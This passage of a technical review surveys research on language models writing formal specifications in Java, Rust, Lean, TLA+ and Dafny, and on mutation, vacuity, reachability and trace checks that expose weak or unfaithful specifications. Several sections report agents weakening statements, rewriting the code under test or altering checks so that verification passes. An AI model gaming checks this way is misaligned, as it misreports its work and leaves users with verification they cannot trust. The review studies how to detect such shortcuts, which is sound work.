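| Rust | Verus proves that the code satisfies the contract | The contract is not trivial, handles all test cases correctly and matches a reference contract | 42.3% |
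| Lean | The statement compiles | Two language models rate it as faithful to the original | 66% |
| TLA+ | TLC finds no violation | The model does something, and the property has an effect on the result | about 17% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in strictness and the studies used different language models.

Many of the specifications in the Java study contained almost nothing. Misu and colleagues ran three published prompting approaches with six language models on 782 Java methods, along with two older tools that do not use language models. OpenJML accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original method without any annotation. In another 5.6%, the code differed from the original, usually because the language model had rewritten the method, so OpenJML had checked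 a different program. With two of the prompting approaches, about a third of the accepted specifications lacked a postcondition, but with the third only 2.6% did.

Completely empty contracts were rare in the Rust study, where Wang and colleagues could prove that a contract was trivial for only 104 of 7,081 accepted programs. Concrete test cases exposed a fault in 23.6%. Most of the other failures in the stricter test are less certain, because Verus failed to prove that the contract matched the reference, which does not show that the two differ. The researchers also identified 61 of 762 references as suspicious and found likely defects in 36 of them.

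The Lean study used 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 87.2% of them into Lean that compiled, and the judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted translations for 57.7% of the 227. (An earlier version of the study, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) Three human reviewers then checked all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. They confirmed 54 as wrong and considered 13 faithful, so most of the gap between the two rates comes from wrong translations.

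Compiling is a weaker check than proving. Lean compiles false statements as readily as true ones, but an attempt to prove a false one would fail. One of the confirmed errors concerns when a complex function has a logarithm. The original requires the function to have no zeros and to satisfy a condition on every closed curve. In the translation, that condition never refers to the curve, so it is always true. The translation therefore claims that every function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false. A proof attempt would have revealed this error, but not the tautologies and impossible assumptions that Zhang and colleagues found in translations by other language models.

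Bisharat and colleagues asked language models to write TLA+ specifications from descriptions of 100 existing ones. TLC then checked the properties named in the original configuration file but used the new specification's definitions of them, so a language model could pass by defining a property that is always true. At first 10.0% of the results counted as correct. After the researchers excluded runs that never left the starting state and properties that had no effect, 1.7% remained. The strongest language model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time and passed TLC 16% of the time. Some specifications failed only because a property's name didn't match the one in the configuration file. When the researchers supplied the names, the strongest model's TLC pass rate rose to 26%.

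People publish empty specifications as well. Bisharat and colleagues collected 146 system specifications with working configurations, but left 46 out of their test because they had only one reachable state. Many of the 46 were test files for the TLA+ tools, where an empty model is harmless. But a language model that learns TLA+ from public files will be trained on them too.

### Contracts without a program

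The Java and Rust studies started from code, which a language model can imitate when writing the contract. Agarwal and colleagues instead gave agents 581 problem descriptions from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked only for the precondition and postcondition. They tested the contracts on hidden cases, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contracts that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their contracts did not compile.

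Testing only with correct examples would have made the results look much better. GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but for almost a fifth of all problems, its contract passed those tests and still accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The difficulty of the problems does not explain this. For 187 of the problems where its contract was wrong, the researchers could also check its attempts to write an ordinary program, and it had solved 153 of them in Python.

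The researchers also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own contracts. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong, or 26%. In the Lean study, a human expert agreed with the judges on 67 of 70 translations that both judges had accepted, but most translations in that group were good to begin with, so this figure doesn't show how often the judges accepted bad ones. In another sample from that study, human reviewers considered six compiling translations unfaithful, and the judges had accepted two of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to think that these judges were better than GPT-5.3-Codex at catching errors.

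### Why a passed check rewards weak statements

An agent usually keeps working until the check passes, and developers may also train it with passed checks as the reward. Either way, a weaker statement that passes counts as much as a better design, and it is often easier to find. Tolmach and Klaus therefore argue that such an agent has an incentive to weaken the statement when it should be looking for the bug.

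Such specifications can arise without any wish to deceive. Houdini, one of the older tools in the Java study, fills in templates to produce many candidate annotations, then deletes those the verifier refutes. This makes the result very likely to pass, but it can leave nothing worth checking. Houdini obtained an accepted specification for 94.2% of the methods in the smaller set of programs, while the best combination of prompt and language model reached 68.3%. Across both sets, a sixth of Houdini's accepted specifications had no postcondition.

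Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of letting an agent see the result of the check. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could run Lean and read the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the judges also rejected 76 translations that compiled, up from 9.

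The judges were especially likely to reject results from long runs. When the agent had access to Lean, they accepted 82.9% of the results it reached in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take longer, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, if an agent needed twenty steps to get a pass, the user has good reason to read the final statement closely.

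Comparing tools by their pass rates gives their developers the same incentive. In the Rust study, AutoVerus and StarVerus both used GPT-4o to generate contracts. AutoVerus got a slightly higher share of its programs accepted (77.0%, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus), but about 13% of its contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

The evidence about training is less direct. Cornish and colleagues suspect that Goedel corrects errors silently because its developers trained it to produce Lean that has a proof. This is plausible, but Goedel and the other specialised models are also far smaller than the general-purpose models that did better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. TLA-Prover's developers added an extra test to their reward, which shows that they expected the problem. It does not show how large the problem would have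 been without the test.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models have greatly reduced the problem in Lean translation. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one attempt each. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. Most of the remaining rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 and found only four real translation errors.

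This result probably slightly overstates how good the new models are. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, the same review procedure had missed about one error in six when compared with human judgments, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rate is unknown. But these problems are small compared with the rise from 21% to 83%.

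The other studies used older models. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and the newest model in the Java study was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agarwal and colleagues got their best result from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These studies therefore probably overstate how often the best current agents fail, although none of the researchers has repeated the tests with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Cornish and colleagues suggest extending their test for silent correction to formal specifications, which would show how a language model handles a description of a faulty system.

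A language model formalizing a textbook theorem only has to translate a claim the textbook already states. For a concurrent system such as a database, somebody usually has to invent the properties, because the code seldom comes with a list of them. The main TLA+ benchmarks omit this step. *SysMoBench* (2025) gives language models invariants written by experts and asks them to adapt the names to a particular TLA+ model. Cheng and colleagues also supplied the properties, so GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs are not evidence that it would have chosen them itself.

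Wayne's observation that language models avoid subtle properties comes from his experience teaching and consulting up to March 2026, and his observation about liveness comes from a session with one client. None of these studies tests whether current models would do better when nobody tells them what to check.

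## Testing whether a specification can reject a wrong system

A check can pass because the system is right or because the properties are too weak to expose its faults. One way to test the properties is to break the system on purpose and repeat the check. If the check still passes, the properties do not rule out the broken system. Tools can do much of this work, and the person running them does not need to know why the original system is correct.

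### Vacuity and reachability checks

A vacuity check uses the substitution already shown for `down ~> takeover` to find parts of a property that don't affect whether the model satisfies it. In the shop, `Answered` requires that a caller who has read the stock gets an answer. Replacing the answer condition with `FALSE` should make TLC report a violation. If TLC still finds no error, no caller ever reads the stock, so `Answered` holds without testing whether callers get answers.

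The check is cheap, but many weak properties get through it. `NeverNegative` does, because putting `FALSE` in its place makes TLC report a violation immediately. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a property compares two values that the same faulty component produces. Suppose `Confirm` also prints a receipt, and a property requires that a receipt exists exactly if something has been sold:

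```
(sold > 0) <=> (receipts > 0)
```

Replacing either side with `FALSE` causes a violation, so the property is not vacuous. But it still holds for the double sale, which produces two sales and two receipts.

A reachability check tests whether a model allows too little to happen. TLA+ cannot directly express that a sale is possible, but Wayne's newsletter Computer Things gives a workaround, which is to assert as an invariant that the desired situation never occurs and then run the checker. For the shop, the invariant is `sold = 0`. TLC should report a violation and print a run in which a caller reads and confirms. If it reports no error, the shop cannot sell anything.

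The expected error, a counterexample to `sold = 0`, shows only that at least one run contains a sale; other runs may contain none. On the TLA+ mailing list, Chris (2022), in *Checking reachability*, was puzzled that TLC had found counterexamples both to a statement of this kind and to its negation. Merz replied that some runs satisfied the statement and others did not. An agent instructed to make every check pass may also change this check so that it passes, so it is safer to keep it in a separate configuration file that states the expected result.

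TLC itself warns when a step in `Next` is never possible. Wang (2020), in *How Can I Specify a State Can Be Reachable in TLC?*, relied on this warning but wanted an error, and Merz recommended the invariant. A user who reads only an agent's summary may never see the warning.

### Breaking the repaired shop

Mutation testing starts from a specification that passes its check. A person or a tool puts one small fault into the model or the program, creating a mutant, and runs the check again. If the check fails, the mutant is killed. The result is a list of surviving mutants, each of which is a wrong system that the properties accept, unless the change did not affect the system's behaviour.

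The repaired shop with two callers is small enough to work through by hand. This version includes the refusal step, and `Answered` counts a refusal as an answer. Two more formulas join the list:

```
NoSale   == sold = 0
SomeSale == <>(sold = 1)
```

`NoSale` is the reachability check, so it should fail. `<>` means "eventually", so `SomeSale` requires the item to sell at some point. Both liveness properties again assume that the shop does not stop while a step remains possible.

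| | Repaired shop | `Confirm` without the comparison | `Confirm` disabled | Refusal always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 10 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| `NeverNegative` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `Conserved` | Passes | Violated | Passes | Passes |
| `NoSale` (should be violated) | Violated | Violated | No error | Violated |
| `Answered` | Passes | Passes | Violated | Passes |
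| `SomeSale` | Passes | Passes | Violated | Violated |

Removing the comparison `stock = seen[c]` brings back the double sale, which violates `Conserved` but not `NeverNegative`. An author who had listed only `NeverNegative` would see this mutant survive and know that a property was missing.

In the mutant with `Confirm` disabled, the stock stays at 1 and nothing sells, so both invariants hold. Adding more invariants would not help, because the mutant's four states are also states of the repaired shop, and any invariant true of the repaired shop is therefore true of the mutant. Only the reachability check and the liveness properties detect that the mutant never sells anything.

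In the last column, the shop may refuse any caller who has read the stock, even while the item is still there. A sale remains possible, so `NoSale` fails as it should, and every caller gets an answer. But the shop can also refuse both callers, and only `SomeSale` rules that out. `SomeSale` refers to the sales count because TLC cannot check the more obvious version, which would require that a `Confirm` step eventually happens. Wayne explains this limitation in *action properties*.

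The table covers only three faults, so it doesn't show whether the specification would reject others. For example, none of the three splits the comparison and the write into two steps, even though the double sale could return that way in the real code.

### Altered outputs

For a program that turns an input into an output, the tester needs only some wrong outputs, not a broken program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses wrong outputs to define two measures. The definitions start from a set T of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output. Altering the outputs gives a second set, M, of pairs that should be wrong.

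- A specification is sound on T if it accepts every pair in T.
- Its completeness is the share of the pairs in M that it rejects.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A specification that accepts everything is sound but 0% complete, and one that rejects everything is 100% complete but not sound.

Lahiri's example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a method returning the common elements of two arrays, a and b. It has two postconditions: every element of the result occurs in both a and b, and no element occurs in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Here is how it does if a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4]:

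| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four altered outputs, so its completeness is 50%. It excludes elements that do not belong in the result but does not require the ones that do, so the empty list satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. The correction replaces the implication `==>` with `<==>`, so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays, which raises completeness to 100%. In the same collection, the automated measures exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

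The score depends on which outputs the tester tries. If M had contained only the lists with too many elements, the original specification would have scored 100%. An altered output can also be correct. If the order doesn't matter, [3, 2] is a correct answer, but accepting it would lower the specification's score.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, avoid this problem by asserting the expected test result and having Dafny prove the assertion from the contract alone. When the test searches for 4 in the array 1, 4, 4, 6, the assertion is that the returned position is 1 or 2. If the postcondition requires the right number only when the position is inside the array, the proof fails, because the contract also allows position 17. Someone has to write these assertions, but a single assertion can cover several correct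 answers.

### Altered programs and altered specifications

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) also open *MutDafny* with the common-elements specification. They deleted the lines that add elements to the result, so the method always returned an empty list, and Dafny still verified it.

MutDafny makes such changes automatically, using 40 kinds of fault, called mutation operators. Thirty, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, come from tools for other programming languages. The other ten, such as swapping two arguments, come from mistakes that programmers had corrected in public Dafny projects. Amaral and colleagues applied the operators to 794 programs and got 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, excluding those that did not compile or on which the verifier timed out.

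That left 30,459 survivors. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of them, from 24 files, by hand, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. More than half of those examined were therefore false alarms. Four of the five weak specifications belonged to programs that language models had written for an earlier study. The fifth, for inserting a value into a search tree, guaranteed that the result was a valid tree but not that it contained the new value.

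A high kill rate can mislead too, because a proof can fail for reasons other than the postcondition. Misu and colleagues examined an earlier score for Java contracts that counted every failed verification as a detected fault. For `changeCase`, an empty contract scored 9% because OpenJML could not prove an unrelated range check in some of the altered code. Across 55 specifications, only 27% of the detections were due to the postcondition. The rest were timeouts and other failures in the altered programs.

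Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, leave the program alone and alter the specification. They start from a Dafny program whose proof passes:

1. The tool makes one small change to the specification.
2. It discards the new version if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the program would satisfy it anyway.
3. It discards the new version if the change has made it vacuous.
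4. It runs the whole proof again with the new version.

If the proof still passes with a stricter specification, the original permits some behaviour that the program never shows, and a person has to decide whether it should. Across the specifications tested, 61 stricter versions passed. Goldweber and colleagues considered 13 of them false positives because the original specification was deliberately loose at that point.

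One real weakness was in the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. For two operations, a server that always returned an error would have satisfied the specification, much as the shop with `Confirm` disabled satisfies both invariants. Finding and understanding this weakness took one or two hours, and the server's developers already knew about it.

IronSpec includes two other tools, and together the three found ten faults in the specifications of six real systems. The simplest tool checks only whether the postconditions mention the inputs and constrain the outputs, but it gave the first hint of five of the ten faults. Two of these five were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have accepted an encryption method that returned a single zero byte for every input.

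Goldweber and colleagues found three more mistakes by writing small proofs about concrete cases in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification did not let a malicious computer forward certain signatures it had received, although a real one could. It also let such a computer use signatures it had never received, which should be impossible. The first mistake hid the second. When the researchers lifted the restriction on forwarding, the safety proof failed, and they could construct a run that broke the protocol's main guarantee.

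IronSpec's mutation test can miss a mistake that the program and the specification share, because the program then satisfies the specification. Goldweber and colleagues call this rare, but it may be more common when one agent writes both from the same misunderstanding.

### Scores as feedback

Misu and colleagues designed Spec-Harness to show which part of a contract to change, which a list of surviving mutants does not show. It produces four scores. Two measure the soundness and completeness of the postcondition, and the other two measure how many valid inputs the precondition admits and how many invalid ones it rejects. For each case, the tool replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes the input and the output. It then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the contract accepts the pair and to try to prove that the contract rejects it. If OpenJML proves neither, the tool excludes the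 case so that inconclusive results cannot distort the score.

Scoring the precondition separately explains much of Houdini's high pass rate. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini never deletes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. Of Houdini's accepted contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

Misu and colleagues also let coding agents see the scores while they worked, then judged the results on tests the agents had not seen. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol wrote contracts that were both largely sound and largely complete for 75% of the methods in one set, up from 60%, and for 41% in another, up from 25%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. It also got fewer contracts verified, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. The scores are only a rough guide, since Spec-Harness's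 verdicts matched those of two human raters on 67 of 100 contracts.

Developers can also use completeness as a reward in training. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model half of the reward for writing a Dafny specification that compiles and verifies, and the other half in proportion to the wrong outputs the specification rejects. One method in the study searches a list for a name. The reference specification required only that the list contain the name if the method reports a match. It rejected two of eight wrong results, because it allowed the method to miss every match. Training with a competing reward, which gave full credit for any specification at least as strong as the reference, produced one that also caught a missed match in the first position and rejected five. Training with SpecRL's reward produced one that required the method to report a match exactly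 when the list contains the name, and it rejected all eight.

On a separate set of programs, SpecRL raised the share of wrong outputs that its largest model's specifications rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%. The share of specifications that Dafny could verify almost doubled, but only to 10.4%. In an experiment with a smaller model, Huang and colleagues stopped rewarding verification. The model's specifications then rejected many more wrong outputs, but Dafny could verify fewer of these specifications than before training. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected outputs without making sure that the program satisfied them.

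There is less evidence for TLA+. *TLA-Prover* reports that its language model passed a mutation test on 9 of 30 new problems, but acknowledges that an invariant can pass this test and still miss the interesting behaviour of a protocol. `NeverNegative` is such an invariant for the shop.

### Two independent formalizations

The checks so far start from a single specification. Another approach is to have two people or agents formalize the same description separately and look for cases where the results disagree. Suppose one writes `sold <= 1` for the shop and the other writes `stock + sold = 1`. Both are true in every reachable state of the repaired design, so comparing them there shows no difference. If TLC starts from all states with values of the right type, it finds one with nothing in stock and nothing sold, which the first formula accepts and the second rejects. The owner then has to say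 whether the shop may lose an item.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this approach on 96 descriptions of clinical trials, which state who may take part, for instance by age or body mass index. One language model turned the numerical conditions into a Dafny predicate. A second model, which did not see the first one's thresholds, read the same text and wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the predicate and the method always gave the same answer.

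| Language model writing the predicate | Language model writing the method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% |

Even two versions written by the same language model disagreed on about two texts in five. For GPT-4.1-mini, agreement fell from 78.6% on texts with one to three conditions to two of 13 cases on texts with eight or more. The newest pair of models agreed less often than GPT-4.1-mini's two versions did, and their versions contradicted each other outright in 42.7% of cases.

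Part of the disagreement comes from the study's design. Maji told the first language model to read literally and the second to consider what the doctors meant, so the two differed in instructions as well as ability. Each had only one attempt. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how well current language models could do, but they show that one translation of a text is weak evidence of what the text means.

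Agreement is evidence only if the two versions are independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, both language models received the same list of extracted facts, which left them no opportunity to disagree, and Dafny verified 50 of 52 cases at the first attempt. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-nano once wrote a method that called the other model's predicate, and Dafny accepted it. Without that case, agreement for the pair falls from 14.3% to 13.2%. Two language models with similar training may also misread a text in the same way, and comparing their versions cannot reveal the error.

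### Deciding which systems are wrong

All these checks show at most that a specification separates some right systems from some wrong ones, and somebody still has to decide which systems are right. SpecRL and Spec-Harness get their correct outputs by running a program they assume is right. If an agent ran the flawed shop to collect its tests, selling one item twice would count as correct, and a specification that forbade it would score as unsound. Maji had no known correct answers to compare against, so when two versions disagreed, it could not determine which was right.

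Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, regards the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct, because people express what they want in ordinary language and no algorithm can establish that a formal text matches it. Tools can reduce the user's work, for example by presenting a single test case for a yes or no answer.

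Mutation testing shows that the shop that may refuse anyone satisfies `NeverNegative`, `Conserved` and `Answered`. If the owner wants to sell to whoever asks first, the specification needs `SomeSale`. But adding `SomeSale` would make the specification wrong if the owner wants to be able to turn away customers who look fraudulent, because the mutant is then a legitimate shop.

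## Specifications that do not describe the actual code

TLC checks a specification, but not whether it matches the code. A specification can therefore have strong properties, kill every mutant and still describe a different system. This can easily happen when a language model writes the specification, because its training data contain published specifications of many well-known protocols, and it may reproduce one of those instead of describing the code.

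In an article for SIGOPS, ACM's operating systems group, the researchers who built Specula describe asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's Raft implementation. The result parsed, ran in TLC and looked polished, but the researchers then noticed that it contained very little specific to etcd. Claude had in effect returned the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper.

TLC's output would not reveal this. Researchers have proved that the Raft protocol provides strong guarantees, such as at most one leader per term. TLC will confirm these for any good copy of the published specification, whatever etcd's code does.

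Code often departs from the protocol it implements. In 2026 Lim, Primi and Padhye, of the testing company Antithesis, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. The most serious one in HashiCorp Raft, a widely used library, comes from an optimization. The Raft paper assumes that a server finishes one operation before it starts the next. HashiCorp's library does this for most messages, but it uses a separate thread for heartbeats, the empty messages a leader sends to show that it is active.

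Suppose server A is still acting as leader in term 5, while the others have elected B for term 6. A client sends A a command, and A prepares a log entry for it. Before A labels the entry with a term, a heartbeat from B arrives on the other thread and raises A's current term to 6. A then labels the entry with term 6, although it never won that term. Some servers store A's entry and others store B's entry in the same position with the same term, so they execute different commands. In a model copied from the paper, handling a heartbeat and creating an entry are separate steps that cannot overlap, so TLC would find no error.

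People also write specifications that don't match the code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examined TLA+ specifications of systems including MongoDB, etcd and Microsoft's Cosmos DB and found that gaps between model and code were common. For example, one step of ZooKeeper's protocol corresponds to several concurrent operations in its code. A human author may know about the simplification, but someone who asks an agent for "a model of our code" has no reason to expect one.

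### Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper

A language model can also misdescribe the code in small ways that look reasonable. SIGOPS gives two examples from Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election.

In the code, each server stores the votes it receives in a map with one entry per sender, so a sender's new vote overwrites its old one. Sonnet's model puts the votes in a set and keeps them all:

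```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \union {newVote}
```

This pattern, where votes accumulate as evidence, is common in textbooks. In a simplified example with three servers, two votes are enough to win. Server 1 votes for server 2, and server 3 votes for itself. Server 2 first votes for itself and then switches to server 3.

| | Votes stored (voter → candidate) | Votes for server 2 | Votes for server 3 |
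|---|---|---|---|
| Map in the code | 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 | 1 | 2 |
| Set in the model | 1→2, 2→2, 2→3, 3→3 | 2 | 2 |

In the model, server 2's withdrawn vote still counts, so both candidates have enough votes to win. TLC could then report two leaders in an election where the code would produce one.

The other error is a condition on the step that handles an incoming message:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
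```

The epoch is the number of the election round, and `logicalClock[s]` is the round server s is in. If the server is in round 1 and a message from round 2 arrives, the condition is false, so the model's server cannot handle the message. A real server first raises its clock to 2 and then processes the message. This happens in every election round, so the model leaves out states that real servers routinely enter.

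The two errors have different consequences for someone who wants to know whether the code is correct. An article on conformance by MongoDB (2025) compares two sets of behaviours, those the code can produce (B<sub>code</sub>) and those the model allows (B<sub>model</sub>). The code conforms if

B<sub>code</sub> ⊆ B<sub>model</sub>.

If this holds, any property true of every behaviour of the model is also true of every behaviour of the code. Extra behaviours in the model can cause false alarms, which somebody will probably investigate. Missing behaviours are more dangerous, because TLC cannot detect bugs in them. The condition on the epoch removes behaviours and so makes safety properties easier to satisfy, just as disabling `Confirm` did in the shop. The set of votes both adds and removes behaviours, since the model reaches a state with both votes but never reaches the one with only the new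 vote.

### What SysMoBench measures

SysMoBench is the researchers' attempt to distinguish a model of a system from a recital of its protocol. It uses eleven systems:

| Group | Systems | Lines of source code |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust | Spinlock, mutex, read-write mutex, ring buffer | 186 to 615 |
| Distributed systems | etcd Raft, Redis Raft, Xline CURP, ZooKeeper leader election | 2,159 to 5,360 |
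| Programs generated by the compiler PGo | Queue, lock server, key-value store based on Raft | 175 to 3,163 |

For each system in the benchmark, the language model receives the source code and a list of the actions to include and the details to omit, so some of the hardest decisions have already been made. For the spinlock, a lock that a thread requests repeatedly until it is free, the model must include locking, unlocking and the repeated attempts, and omit details such as debugging output.

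Scoring has four phases. The weights come from SysMoBench's documentation, and the results from SIGOPS, which reports on eleven language models in 2026.

| Phase | Weight | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 15% | The specification parses | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | 15% | TLC can run the model's actions without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | 35% | The model's steps match recorded steps of the real system | About 46% on average |
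| Invariants | 35% | The model satisfies properties that experts wrote | About 41% on average, from 16% to 81% |

Gemini 3.1 had the highest invariant score, 81%. Scores differed greatly between easy and hard systems, which the averages don't show. On the Asterinas locks, nearly every language model did well in all four phases. On systems such as etcd and Redis Raft, some models did not run, and most of those that did scored between 10% and 50% for conformance and invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on both Redis Raft and CURP.

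To measure conformance, the researchers record runs of the real system and cut each recording into transition windows. Each window contains the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. TLC starts the model in the first state and checks whether the model's version of the action can lead to the second. In the ZooKeeper example, a window might start with the server in round 1 and a message from round 2, and end with the server in round 2. Sonnet's model fails this check because its version of the action cannot happen from that starting state.

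Each window counts separately, so each action gets its own pass rate. These rates show which part of the model is wrong, whereas replaying a whole run stops at the first mismatch.

A specification can satisfy most of its invariants and still match the code poorly. In the first version of *SysMoBench*, an agent used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate etcd's code into TLA+ statement by statement. The result satisfied 92.31% of the experts' invariants, but only 15.38% of the code's recorded actions conformed to it. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 69.23% on invariants and 7.69% on conformance, and none of the other three language models wrote a specification of etcd that parsed.

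*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models. Four Claude models each wrote a specification of the Asterinas spinlock in JavaScript, using a structure similar to TLA+. All four passed the syntax, runtime and invariant phases. For conformance, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 25 of 28 windows, Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 matched 14 each, and Haiku 4.5 matched 6.

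Haiku's specification never left its initial state, so it satisfied every invariant. It matched only the six windows in which the state was the same before and after. A conformance score therefore needs a baseline, which here is 21% for a system that does nothing.

Fable 5's specification satisfied mutual exclusion but failed all eleven windows in which a thread released the lock. It failed because it tracked each thread's status in an extra variable that the recordings did not contain. The test assigned values only to the recorded variables, so the extra one kept the wrong value and blocked the release. The specification could release the lock when it started from its own initial state. The failure came partly from the format Dubray had asked for, and with a simpler format all four models matched every window.

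The simpler format did not help with etcd. None of 20 attempts passed all the phases, although a specification Dubray wrote by hand matched all 97 windows. Dubray concludes that the difficulty at this scale is understanding the protocol, and that neither a different format nor a more familiar language can solve this.

### From single prompts to agents

The SysMoBench averages describe language models that answer a prompt, and agents that can explore a repository and run tools do considerably better. SIGOPS reports that Specula has full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's current tasks. Cheng and colleagues also applied the benchmark's measures to five systems outside it, including MongoDB, and counted the bugs each agent found:

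| Agent | Conformance | Invariants | Overall | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 70% | 84% | 81% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools (Opus 4.8) | 75% | 82% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula (Opus 4.8) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula (Sonnet 4.6) | 90% | 90% | 93% | 10 |
| Specula (Haiku 4.5) | 51% | 17% | 47% | 0 |

Access to the TLA+ tools made almost no difference. According to Cheng and colleagues, the plain agents already knew enough TLA+ but lacked feedback from the running system.

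A formal model can agree with every recorded step it covers and still be too coarse to contain the bug. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula scored 93% but found a sixth as many bugs as with Opus 4.8 (last column). Its formal models were less complete with Sonnet, and the plain agents often left out the behaviour that mattered.

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on 205 specifications. The abstract gives success rates of up to 26.6% for parsing and 8.6% for passing TLC, which are much lower than those in SysMoBench. Three things explain the difference.

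The two rates come from 25 mostly small open language models, many with eight billion parameters or fewer. The study's five commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, none later than 4.5. The task was also different, because the models were given English comments but no source code, and had to produce a specification of a protocol or a puzzle such as the Towers of Hanoi. After setting aside examples for prompts and tuning, Bisharat and colleagues had 26 specifications left for the test.

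The two rates also come from different prompts. A prompt with three examples produced the 26.6% (173 of 650 attempts), but none of these passed TLC. A prompt that guided the language model through the parts of a specification produced rates of 24.9% and 8.6%. The other prompts scored zero because of technical failures, such as missing modules and conflicting directories, so their scores are not evidence that the specifications were wrong. The study is useful for people who want to run a small model on their own computer, but it gives little indication of what current agents can do. It also could not test whether the specifications matched the code, because there was no code.

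### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Trace validation is the usual remedy for a model that doesn't match its code. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024), in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, break it down as follows:

1. Each machine logs the relevant events while the system runs.
2. A program merges the logs into a single one.
3. A "trace specification" defines T, the set of all behaviours that are consistent with the log.
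4. TLC checks whether T and S, the set of behaviours the model allows, have at least one behaviour in common.

T can contain many behaviours because the log seldom records everything. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) turn the last step into an ordinary search with one added constraint, so that TLC explores the model but keeps only the steps that match the next log entry.

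The shop shows how this works. Suppose the real code splits the repaired model's `Confirm` into two database commands, and in one test both callers pass the comparison before either writes. The programmer has the code log stock and sales after each read and each write:

```
Trace == << <<1,0>>, <<1,0>>, <<1,0>>, <<0,1>>, <<0,2>> >>

TraceNext == /\ i < Len(Trace)
             /\ i' = i + 1
             /\ Next
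             /\ <<stock', sold'>> = Trace[i + 1]
```

The variable `i` counts the log entries that TLC has matched so far. Two reads match the second and third entries, and a confirmation matches the fourth. The stock is then 0 while the second caller still holds 1, so the model does not allow another confirmation. No step leads to `<<0,2>>`, so TLC cannot get past the fourth entry. This shows the programmer where the code did something the model does not allow.

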